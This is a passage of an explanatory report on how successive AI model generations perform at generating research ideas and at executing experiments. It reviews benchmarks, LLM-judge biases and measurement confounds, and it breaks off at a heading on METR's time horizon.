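# How AI Models' Ability to Generate and Carry Out Research Ideas Changes Across Generations

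## The stages of a research project and what it means to compare model generations

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, people have used them for more and more research tasks, from suggesting questions to writing experiment code, running it and interpreting the results. These tasks require two abilities, proposing research worth doing and carrying it out. The two may improve at different speeds, and researchers measure them differently. People or other models usually grade a proposal by reading it, whereas many experiments end in a number that a script can compute.

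Most of the measurements come from machine learning, where an experiment may take a few hours on one graphics processor (GPU) and a program can score the outcome. Most research in chemistry and sociology doesn't work this way, so a finding about machine-learning research may not apply to those fields.

### One small project from start to finish

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) built a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for judgement about experiments, and they published one example task that is not part of the scored set. The task is to choose training data for a small language model. The researcher picks 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from a pool of about 5 billion, taken from raw web text in nine languages that still contains cookie notices, spam and navigation menus. The model has about 33.5 million parameters, and the training script is fixed apart from a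 few settings. Everything has to fit into 40 hours on a single H100, a type of Nvidia GPU.

The score is the model's average loss on clean text that it has not seen:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{l=1}^{9} L_l, \qquad L_l = -\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{i=1}^{N_l} \log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

Here $N_l$ is the number of test tokens in language $l$, and a lower score is better. Every language counts equally, which is awkward because the pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu.

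The first stage of a research project is choosing the problem, and in this case Jaffe and Sherburn had already chosen it. Someone free to choose might have decided that studying a model this small would reveal little about large ones, and worked on something else.

The next stage is choosing an approach. One could have an existing model grade every document for quality and keep the best, repeat the scarce Zulu text several times, or put the cleanest documents last, since the script reads them in the order given. The rules allow all three. Each is an idea in the ordinary sense, and a reviewer could form an opinion of it before any model is trained.

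The next step is to choose an experiment. The first one in Jaffe and Sherburn's illustration is simple. It gives each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, with no filtering, and repeats the Basque and Zulu pools until their shares are full, which takes more than four passes for Zulu. This run provides a baseline for measuring how much filtering helps.

Implementing the experiment means writing code that builds the list of documents, starting the training, fixing crashes and scoring the finished model. Mistakes at this stage can go unnoticed. The plan, for example, calls for shuffling the documents across languages. If the code skips the shuffle, the model trains on one language after another. The training still finishes normally and nothing in the output looks wrong, but the loss reflects the order of the languages as well as their balance.

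Each experiment produces nine losses and their mean, which someone has to interpret. Suppose the Zulu loss is far above the others. The cause could be that 12 million tokens are too few, that repeating them did harm, or that the Zulu pool contains many pages in other languages, because the software that assigned the languages makes errors. If a later run with filtering lowers the mean by 0.01, a careful researcher would check whether this is a real gain by measuring how much the loss changes when the same documents are shuffled differently. The interpretation of each result then shapes the next experiment, until the 40 hours run out.

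### Names for the parts

*Ideation* is stating a research question and an approach to it before running any experiment. *Implementation* is writing, debugging and running the code or procedure an experiment needs. *Execution* is turning a stated idea into a valid result. It always includes implementation, and in a full project it also includes some judgement. *Research taste* is the general term for judgement about which problems are worth solving, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *Experimental taste* is the part of research taste used once the problem is fixed to choose successive experiments and interpret their results.

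Choosing the next experiment involves both ideation and execution. "Keep only the best tenth of the German pages" is a small idea, proposed before anyone knows the outcome, and it can be shrewd or pointless. But such choices are also part of carrying out a larger idea. Someone given the idea "filter the pool for quality" must decide how strict the filter should be, whether to exempt Zulu because there is so little of it, and when to give up on the approach. Nobody could have written all these decisions into the proposal, because they depend on results that did not exist yet. Under the definitions above, the opening proposal is ideation, and choices made once the experiments have begun are experimental taste, which is part of execution.

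This division is a convention, and other papers divide research differently. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026), a survey of AI tools for every stage from idea to publicity, treats idea generation as one stage and groups coding, experiments and the interpretation of results in another. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) lists four activities: coming up with and prioritising ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing results. It counts writing code as part of design. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) splits research taste into a strategic part, "picking what mountain to climb on", and a tactical part, choosing how to climb it. The tactical part includes experimental design and the analysis of results. Jaffe and Sherburn contrast implementation with research taste as a whole, so they put choosing a problem and choosing an experiment in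 the same category.

Two studies of "execution" may measure different abilities. An agent given a fully specified experiment only has to implement it, while an agent given a one-page idea and a GPU also needs experimental taste, so its score reflects both abilities.

People who forecast AI progress want to track ideas and execution separately, since each could speed up research by a different route and either could become the bottleneck. Faster implementation saves labour, while better judgement about what to try saves computing time because fewer runs are wasted. Better judgement would therefore help even a laboratory whose GPUs were already fully used. Forecasters who have only coding scores have to guess how well models choose what to try, and Chan and colleagues point out that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering, not generating and prioritising ideas.

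### Agents, judges and blind review

An *agent* is a model that acts through tools over many steps, and its *scaffold* is the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In TasteVal, the model under test has a shell for reading files, web search and a command to wait for an experiment to finish. It cannot run experiment code. A separate coding agent, the same one for every model, implements each experiment and reports back. Other studies divide the work earlier, between an *ideator*, the model that proposes an idea, and an *executor*, the model or person that carries it out.

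An *LLM judge* is a language model that scores the output of another model. Many studies of ideas use LLM judges because they are cheap and not subject to fatigue. In *blind review*, the reviewers, human or not, grade work without knowing who or what wrote it, so that any bias for or against machines, or a particular company's machines, is less likely to affect the grade.

### Two ways to put models in order

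A *model generation* is a group of models released at about the same time. The simplest way to order generations is by release date. Release dates are public and need no estimating, but a later model is not always stronger, because companies release small, cheap models alongside large ones and some developers trail the leaders. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 after o1, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates GPT-4.5's general capability at 2.09 and o1's at 2.28 on the paper's scale. Fitting a trend to release dates therefore requires choosing which models to include. Jaffe and Sherburn include only models that were at the frontier when released.

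The other way is to order models by a general capability score. The usual choice is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI computes from results on many benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The difficulty it has to overcome is that old and new models have rarely taken the same tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows a solution from school examinations, item response theory, which estimates how able the students are and how hard the papers are at the same time. For a model $m$ and a benchmark $b$,

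$$\text{expected score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability (its ECI), $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is a slope that determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a difficulty of 145.4, a model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI. Release dates play no part in the calculation.

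Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot be right about everything. They found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, lists the areas that the ECI draws on as coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing, with no separate category for proposing research. An execution score that rises with the ECI does so partly because the index already includes similar work, in its coding and agentic tasks. The same overlap can't be assumed for scores that measure research ideas.

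### What can pass for a better generation

Suppose a model from 2024 scores 40% on a test and a model from 2026 scores 60%. The newer model may well be better, but several other things tend to change between generations, and any of them can produce the same gap.

The scaffold is perhaps the most underrated factor. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents on CORE-Bench v1.1, where the task is to rerun a published paper's code and recover its results. GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort scored 51.3% in a scaffold named CORE-Agent and 94.9% in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent, so applying the same correction to every model's score in that scaffold would not work. In a third scaffold, OpenCode, Opus 4.6 scored 82.1% and GPT-5.4, at high effort, scored 84.6%. Opus 4.6 therefore looks about twice as good as GPT-5.4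 in CORE-Agent, but about equal to it in OpenCode. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues report more generally that a scaffold that helps some models a great deal may do little for others, or even hold them back. Using one scaffold for every generation therefore doesn't fully solve the problem, although it is better than letting the scaffold vary without recording it.

Comparisons between generations also depend on effort and spending. Most recent models have a setting for how long they reason before they act, and longer reasoning costs more. Jaffe and Sherburn measure a model by its *compute multiplier*, the computing time an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs. Claude Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, had 0.84 at maximum effort. The margins of error are wide, but on these figures,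 comparing the new model at low effort with the old one at maximum would show a decline between generations.

Newer models are also trained on more recent text, which may contain the answers to a test. For example, a test of research judgement might require a model to pick which of two papers from 2025 became influential. A model whose training text ends in 2024 has to predict the answer, but the training text of a model with a 2026 cutoff may have included both papers and the work that cited them, so the newer model could score higher without having better judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight scored tasks private because of this risk. The data-selection task above is now public, so it would be a poor test for any model trained on text from after its publication.

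A benchmark can change while keeping the same name, or nearly the same. Opus 4.5 in the CORE-Agent scaffold scored 42.2% on the original CORE-Bench Hard, according to the Princeton leaderboard's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. Nadgir and colleagues report 82.1% for the same model on v1.1, in a scaffold of the same name, after they corrected 15 errors in the tasks, dealt with 20 tasks that had shortcuts to the answer, and added ten new tasks. Changes to the scaffold may explain some of the difference, but none of it comes from a new model generation. Grading can also change a score when the tasks stay the same. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists Opus 4.5 in another scaffold at 77.8%, and at 95.5% after people checked the grading by hand.

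Research ideas pose a particular measurement problem because another model often judges them. In a test on medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every LLM judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and that judges favoured answers from their own model family by about as much. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how much more often a judge prefers its own family than other judges do. The difference was 3.8 points for Gemma and 2.6 for LLaMA, but minus 2.8 for Qwen, which preferred its own family less often than other judges did. Family preference is also difficult to separate from merit, since the judge's family may be better, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses several attempts to adjust for this. If the newest model in a comparison belongs to the judge's family and the older ones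 do not, some of its lead may be family preference. Hiding the names does not solve the problem, because the judges in the medical test favoured their own answers even with the names hidden, and revealing the names did not make the preference any stronger.

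## How good newer models' ideas look before they are tested

Researchers estimate the quality of an untested research idea by asking experts or a language model to rate the proposal, or by waiting to see whether other people publish something similar.

Researchers can assess untested ideas with expert ratings, an LLM judge or comparison with later papers, but none of these methods shows that an idea would work. Expert ratings show whether people who know a field would back an idea, which is how conferences and laboratories already choose, but they take a lot of skilled time. An LLM judge is cheaper, but its scores show only which set of ideas has more of the qualities it favors, so someone has to check separately that those are the right qualities. Comparison with later papers depends less on opinion, and it can show that a model anticipated work that other researchers later thought worth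 doing. But it counts a good idea that nobody pursued as a failure, and it can't be used on a new model until enough later papers have been published.

### Experts' ratings of models' ideas

The best-known expert comparison of AI and human research ideas is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* by Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024). They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Some wrote research ideas, and others reviewed those ideas and a model's ideas without knowing which were which. On a ten-point scale, the reviewers rated the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and the human ideas 4.84.

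The study compared human and AI ideas on the same topics, because a model free to choose might have picked subjects that reviewers happen to find fresh. It also used a language model to rewrite all the proposals in one style, because reviewers can often recognise a model's prose. The gap in novelty is therefore unlikely to come from fashionable topics or polished wording.

The result still has limits. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, recalls that the reviewers found the AI ideas less feasible than the human ones, and that they agreed poorly with each other about novelty. The AI ideas also came from a single generation of models, so the study provides a starting point and no trend. (In 2025 the same three researchers had people carry out some of the ideas, which is a separate test.)

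*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports more recent expert ratings of proposals in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in answer to 45 questions. The scaffold drafted 80 proposals per question and kept three, so the experts saw a selection of the model's better work. Ten safety researchers scored the 135 selected proposals from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant a typical LLM idea, 2 meant surprisingly good for an LLM but weak for a human, 3 meant the level of a research trainee, and 5 meant the level of a full-time researcher. The 1,071 scores averaged about 2.5. Roughly half were 3 or higher, and only 20 were a 5.

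These ratings can't show a trend since 2024, because the fields, scales and raters all differ and the safety researchers scored no human proposals for comparison. They do give a rough idea of quality in early 2026, when experts rated a strong model's heavily filtered safety proposals, on average, between "weak for a human" and trainee work.

The experts also disagreed a great deal. When Baig and colleagues compared researchers' first preferences between two proposals with those of other researchers, the two matched only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after pairs of researchers discussed their differences, counting only judgements that the rater called strongly confident. Some of the disagreement came from one researcher misreading the proposal (17% of cases). In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique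 would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. More discussion can correct a misreading, but researchers would have to run an experiment to find out whether a technique generalises.

Expert ratings can still be useful for comparing models. If reviewers disagree at random, averaging over many ideas removes most of the noise, which is why the 2024 study could find a difference in novelty. But averaging doesn't remove errors in judgment that the reviewers share.

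### Scores from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2

Comparing generations requires scoring ideas from several of them with the same procedure. *LigBench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this for four OpenAI models. Each model proposed ten ideas on each of 11 AI research topics, including reinforcement learning, image generation, AI safety and robotics, for a total of 110 ideas per model.

Their method compares each idea with real papers. A language model first reduces the idea to four parts: its aim, its main advance, its methods and its experimental design. This step is meant to stop the judge from favouring ideas that simply have longer descriptions. The system then retrieves related papers from a set of 11,164 submissions to ICLR and NeurIPS, two large machine-learning conferences, whose human reviewers had already scored them. An LLM judge decides whether the new idea or the paper is better on overall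 rating, contribution and soundness. After each comparison the idea's score $s$ changes by a version of the Elo system used in chess:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_R - s)/1.5}}, \qquad s_{\text{new}} = C\big(s + K(S - E)\big)$$

Here $s_R$ is the paper's score, $E$ is the new idea's expected chance of winning, and $S$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The step size, $K$, starts at 0.5 and shrinks by 5% with each comparison. $C$ keeps the score between 0 and 5. An idea with a score of 2.5 has an expected chance of about 32% against a paper with a score of 3.0, so winning its first comparison raises its score to about 2.84. The comparisons continue until the score settles.

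The system scores novelty differently, mostly by searching a database of published papers and measuring how similar the closest ones are to the idea. That measure makes up 70% of the score, and a language model's rating makes up the rest.

The table gives the averages on the 0-to-5 scale. It includes 50 papers submitted to NeurIPS 2025, which Wang and colleagues put through the same procedure, and two idea-generation frameworks, CoI and SciPIP.

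| Source of the ideas | Rating | Contribution | Soundness | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.51 | 1.26 | 1.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.88 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5 | 3.69 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 2.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.97 | 3.39 | 3.02 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5 inside CoI | 3.47 | 3.00 | 2.49 | 2.47 |
| GPT-5 inside SciPIP | 2.62 | 1.90 | 3.24 | 2.27 |
| Rejected NeurIPS papers | 2.04 | 2.03 | 1.54 | 2.23 |
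| Accepted NeurIPS papers | 2.55 | 2.43 | 1.85 | 2.63 |

Every measure rises with each model, but most of the rise comes between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. OpenAI released those two models four months apart, in April and August 2025, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were released almost a year apart and differ much less. One likely reason is that GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4.1 does not. Testing OpenAI's earlier reasoning models would have helped separate the effect of reasoning from that of other changes, but Wang and colleagues didn't test any.

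The Elo formula helps explain why the step looks so large. Reviewers rated the papers in the comparison set 2.83 on average. Against a paper with that rating, the formula gives an idea with GPT-4o's average score a 4% chance of winning and one with GPT-5.2's an 85% chance. Improving from slightly worse than most papers to slightly better can therefore move ideas across much of the scale, if the judge is consistent.

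The absolute scores are harder to believe. GPT-5.2's ideas scored higher than accepted NeurIPS papers on everything except novelty, and by more than a full point on soundness. But the judge gave accepted papers from 2025 a rating of only 2.55, below the average of 2.83 that human reviewers gave a pool in which more than a third of the papers had been rejected. The procedure does rank accepted papers above rejected ones, but its scores are evidently on a different scale from the human reviewers' scores, so the table doesn't show that GPT-5.2 has better ideas than published researchers.

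#### How well the judge agrees with people

Wang and colleagues checked pairwise judging in two ways. They took 269 pairs of papers on similar subjects and asked several models which paper reviewers had scored higher. GPT-5 was right 82% of the time on overall rating, 70% on contribution and 83% on soundness, and its errors were usually on pairs with almost equal scores. GPT-4o was right 55%, 62% and 75% of the time, and GPT-4.1 was no better. They also had AI researchers with PhD-level training compare 100 pairs of ideas. The LLM judge agreed with the researchers on 71% of pairs for rating, 79% for contribution and 73% for soundness. With 100 pairs, each of these agreement rates could be off by about nine points.

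These results are decent compared with how often experts agree with each other, but they have some weaknesses. The conference reviews are public, so a newer judge may have been trained on some of them. The human check covered pairs in general, and experts weren't asked whether GPT-5's ideas beat GPT-4o's. Wang and colleagues also don't name the judge behind the scores in the table. If the judge was GPT-5 or GPT-5.2, it scored its own ideas as well as those of older GPT models.

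#### Frameworks for generating ideas

An idea-generation framework has a model read papers, draft ideas and revise them in set steps. Two such frameworks, CoI and SciPIP, ran on GPT-5, so comparing them with GPT-5 given a simple prompt isolates the framework's effect. CoI scored lower than the simple prompt on all four measures, while SciPIP scored higher on soundness but much lower on rating and contribution. Wang and colleagues suggest that such frameworks may help weaker models and constrain stronger ones, but they ran neither framework on an older model, so this is a guess.

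Structure seems to help more when the task is to plan experiments in detail. In *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models the research question, related work and method for each of 300 published machine-learning papers and asked for a full experimental plan. A judge compared each plan with what the original researchers had done and awarded up to five points for each of six parts: the main experiments, the ablations (which remove one component to see whether it matters), further analyses, and the choice of datasets, baselines and metrics. An invented dataset or an unsuitable metric meant a zero for that part.

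The average score was 14.81 out of 30. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best with 18.62, followed by GPT-5.2 with 18.22. Models were much better at identifying which kinds of experiment a claim needs than at choosing the materials. Claude's plans scored 4.62 out of five for further analyses and 2.01 for datasets. Web search didn't fix this, and GPT-5.2's total fell to 16.77 when it could search. Its total rose to 20.47 when Liu and colleagues split the work into stages, with separate tools for choosing datasets and baselines and for planning experiments.

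The seven models all date from about the same time, so these figures don't show a trend. The judge, GPT-5.2, was also one of the models tested. A sound plan may also lose points because it differs from the one the original team chose. Even so, the weakness in datasets and baselines appears in every model tested, which suggests that an idea can earn a good overall rating even when the details needed to test it are poor.

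### Comparing ideas with later papers

Jiang tested whether ideas match research that people later published and cited. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, produced 200 ideas on ten AI topics. For half of them it worked from papers published before June 2023, and for the other half it had only the name of the topic. Jiang then compared each idea with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025, using software that turns texts into vectors and measures how close they are. A paper counted as a match if the similarity was at least 0.96. Each paper $p$ had an impact score

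$$h(p) = 0.6\,\hat{c}(p) + 0.4\,v(p)$$

where $\hat{c}$ is its citation count rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $v$ is 1 if it appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. An idea received the score of its best match, or zero if it had none.

Of the ideas based on earlier papers, 81% matched at least one paper, compared with 42% of those written without any reading, and their average score was 2.5 times as high. An LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, rated the two groups almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of ten. It rated the ideas written without reading as more novel and more likely to have an impact. One of these, a game-theoretic framework for alignment in multi-agent systems, got 8.0 from the judge but matched no paper. Among the ideas based on reading, those the judge rated as more novel tended to score lower on later impact (correlation −0.29).

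Jiang concludes that LLM judges favor ideas that sound novel. That may be right, but part of the negative correlation comes from how HindSight works. An idea scores only if it closely resembles a real paper, which unusual ideas are less likely to do. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity. LigBench's novelty score has the opposite bias, since it is higher for ideas that differ more from existing papers. A bold idea that nobody takes up would score well on LigBench's novelty measure and zero on HindSight.

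A bigger problem is that Llama-3.3-70B's training text runs to December 2023, six months past the June cutoff, so the model may have read some of the "future" papers during training. One of the best matches was IP-Adapter, a method for controlling image generation, which was published in August 2023. Jiang describes the gap as a safety margin, but a safety margin would require the training text to end before the cutoff. The comparison between the two groups of ideas is more reliable than the match rates themselves, since the same model wrote both.

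Jiang used only one generator, so HindSight contains no evidence about differences between model generations. Extending it to newer models would be awkward because each has later training text and needs a later cutoff, which leaves less time for papers to appear and collect citations. A fair test of a model from 2026 would have to wait until about 2028 to have a window as long as Jiang's.

*TastyBench* (December 2025) tests a model's judgement instead of its proposals, by measuring how well it can predict which research will turn out to be useful. It measures usefulness by citation velocity, $V(t) = dC/dt$, where $C$ is the number of citations a paper has collected by time $t$. In practice, it ranks papers by the slope of a straight line fitted to their citation counts. This measure needs no experts and favours methods that many other researchers can reuse, so it is a reasonable indicator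 of what speeds up a field but a poor one of the value of a correct result that few people need. It also reflects influences unrelated to the quality of the idea, such as the fame of the laboratory.

### Whether LLM judges can be trusted

Language models' ratings of each other's ideas would be more useful if the models had good judgement about research. Baig and colleagues tested that judgement on 92 pairs of proposals, drawn from ratings by the safety researchers in their study. In each pair, one researcher, strongly confident after discussion, had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would pick the same winner 77% of the time. The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, and the rest scored within the range that guessing would produce.

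With 92 pairs, guessing alone can easily give a result ten points above or below 50%, so Fable 5 is only just outside that range. With 19 models tested, one may fall outside it by luck. However, Fable 5 improved steadily with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum, and showed the same pattern when it scored proposals one at a time. Results show no clear trend with release date, and Opus 5, which Anthropic released after Fable 5, performed near chance.

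Some of the failures occurred because the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it came from, although they were told not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected. Swapping the order of two proposals also shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

A commenter on the *TASTE* post at LessWrong, an online forum, objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals and then an hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The labels used as the human standard therefore reflect quick expert reactions, and a model that disagrees with some of them could be right.

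GPT-5 could pick the better of two conference papers 82% of the time, while newer models did little better than chance on safety proposals. Differences between the tasks could explain this gap. The papers have public reviews, and their scores reflect finished work, whereas the safety proposals were new and nobody had carried them out. The safety proposals also all came from one model and had passed the same filters, which had removed the obvious failures. Comparing GPT-4o's ideas with GPT-5's is probably closer to the easier task of judging papers, because the two sets may differ in obvious ways, while comparing GPT-5's with GPT-5.2's is closer to the harder task of judging safety proposals.

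#### The tendency to approve

LLM judges are also consistently too lenient. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,099 ICLR submissions into proposals by removing the results, then asked 12 models whether each experimental design could properly test its hypothesis. Conference reviewers had rated 458 of the papers low for soundness and 641 high. On average, the models approved 74.0% of the proposals from the low-rated papers.

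The comparison is a little unfair because the reviewers had seen the results and the models had not. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same material the models saw. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged weak. They did respond to content, since GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1% when the experiments plainly didn't fit the hypothesis, but they tend to miss subtler flaws.

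Under a stricter prompt to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, false approvals dropped to 19.9%, but the models now recognised only 36.2% of the good proposals. Comparing generations on false approvals alone would be misleading, because a judge can lower that rate by rejecting more proposals. It is fairer to average the share of good proposals approved and the share of bad ones rejected, since a judge that approves or rejects everything gets 50%.

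| Judge and prompt | Weak proposals rejected | Strong proposals approved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard | 5.5% | 98.9% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o, strict | 87.1% | 25.0% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 64.6% | 74.6% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard | 13.8% | 98.4% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, strict | 73.4% | 55.1% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 26.0% | 96.1% | 61.1% |
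| Gemini 3.1 Pro, strict | 89.1% | 35.9% | 62.5% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 seems to judge soundness better than the older GPT-4o, since it is well ahead when each model is at its best. The gap is similar when the human researchers' judgements are the standard. Google's Gemini models show no such gain. The newer one looks better with the standard prompt, but the older one does slightly better when each has the prompt that suits it.

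### Which part of the rise is secure

If a judge is equally generous to every model, all the scores rise together and the differences between models remain, so generosity alone doesn't create a false trend. LigBench is fairly well protected against generous judging because its judge has to choose between an idea and a paper and cannot approve both.

Random mistakes can't explain the jump between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 either. If the judge picked the wrong side at random in 29% of comparisons, even the worst ideas would win about 29% of the time and the scores would bunch towards the middle, but the actual scores are spread out. Only a consistent preference for something in the newer ideas could produce a gap this large. HindSight gives reason to suspect that some of this preference is for technical vocabulary or confident framing. But the judge agreed with human researchers on more than 70% of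 pairs, so the whole gap is unlikely to come from qualities experts don't value.

GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 write proposals on AI topics that look clearly better than those of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to an LLM judge, and probably to experts too. The size of the improvement is uncertain because it depends on an unnamed judge and on a scale on which accepted papers score strangely low.

The smaller gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, 0.29 points on overall rating, is uncertain because Wang and colleagues give no margin of error for it. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, overall rating rose by 3.3 points but novelty rose by only 0.7, and just 0.05 of that came after GPT-5. There is also no good evidence that the newer models' ideas are better than those of working researchers, since expert scores for Opus 4.6's safety proposals suggest trainee level or below.

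## How well successive models carry out experiments they are given

Execution is easier to grade than ideas, at least when someone else has supplied the question or the target. An agent either recovers a paper's accuracy figure or fails to, and a training script either runs faster than before or doesn't. The main benchmarks ask an agent to reproduce published work, to build a model that does well on a given metric, or to improve existing research code within a time limit. The agent may need experimental taste to get there, but it never has to decide whether the problem was worth solving. (ResearchGym asks for more, since it withholds a paper's method and leaves the agent to find one.)

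### Reproducing published work

CORE-Bench is the least demanding of these tests, because the agent already has the original code. Researchers at Princeton built it from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, so it is one of the few that reach beyond machine learning. In the hard version, the agent has to install whatever the code needs, run the code and answer questions about the output. It passes a task only if every answer is right. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account of how much Claude contributes to the company's research, AI systems passed roughly 20% of the tasks in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, meaning that scores were so close to the maximum that it could no longer measure further progress.

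Corrected grading explains some of that rise, but it added only about 18 points to Claude Opus 4.5's score, so most of the progress since 2024 is real. But among the newest models, a difference in scores is as likely to come from the scaffold or the grading as from the models themselves.

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, gives the agent no code. The agent reads one of 20 machine-learning papers and must write a program from scratch to reproduce the main results. OpenAI worked with the researchers who wrote the papers to break the job into 8,316 small requirements, which cover the code, whether it runs, and whether the results match. An LLM judge marks each requirement as met or not, and the score is a weighted average. At launch, the best agent in a simple scaffold, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. It earned most of its credit for writing code and little for running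 it successfully. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1.

EXP-Bench, also from 2025, gives agents research questions and starter code drawn from 51 published papers. For each question, agents must design an experiment, implement it, run it and draw a conclusion. They sometimes scored 20% to 35% on a single part, such as design or implementation, but completed every part correctly in only 0.5% of cases.

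Those two figures are more consistent than they look. If an agent has a 30% chance of getting each of four independent parts right, it has a 0.8% chance of getting all four right. With a 90% chance on each part, it has a 66% chance. Tripling the success rate on each part therefore raises the combined rate about eightyfold. Benchmarks that demand complete success make early models look incapable and can then make ordinary progress look like a sudden leap, while a benchmark with partial credit, such as PaperBench, shows the same progress as a gradual rise. The launch scores of both benchmarks are for models from 2024 and early 2025, which are several generations behind those of late 2026.

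### Building models and improving code

OpenAI's MLE-bench (October 2024) consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. The agent receives the data and the metric, and wins a medal if its result would have earned one on the human leaderboard. At launch, o1-preview using the AIDE scaffold won at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. The design's weakness is that a newer model may have read about the winning approach during training, since the competitions are old and many winners have described their solutions in public.

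RE-Bench (November 2024) avoids this by using new tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, wrote seven research-engineering problems, such as making a piece of GPU code run faster. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 means matching METR's own strong solution. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per task, the best agents of late 2024 scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high.

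Whether a model beats people on RE-Bench depends on the time limit. Agents quickly find the obvious improvements, while people gain more from extra hours, probably because they learn from what they have tried. A benchmark with a short limit will favour the agents, which matters because most research projects take far longer than two hours.

#### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic runs a similar task on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

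Anthropic produced these figures for its own models and doesn't state how much time or computing each model used. It warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and cautions against reading 52x as a gain for real training runs. In METR's tests, based on a public contest to train a small language model quickly, the agents started from code that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best models' real gains were only about 1 to 1.5 percent.

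Opus 4 and Mythos Preview started from the same code and faced the same checks, so the difference between their results is good evidence that Claude improved a great deal in a year at optimising code against a fixed target. The comparison with people is weaker, because a researcher who reaches 4x in a day might get much further in a month, and Anthropic gives no figure for that.

In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, argues that Anthropic has shown only faster coding, entirely under human control, and that general intelligence will require new ideas. His description fits this task in that people chose the goal, the metric and the checks. But going from a 3x to a 52x speedup takes more than typing code quickly. A model has to guess which parts of the code are slow, test the guess and build on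 what worked, which is a small version of what an experimenter does.

### METR's time horizon

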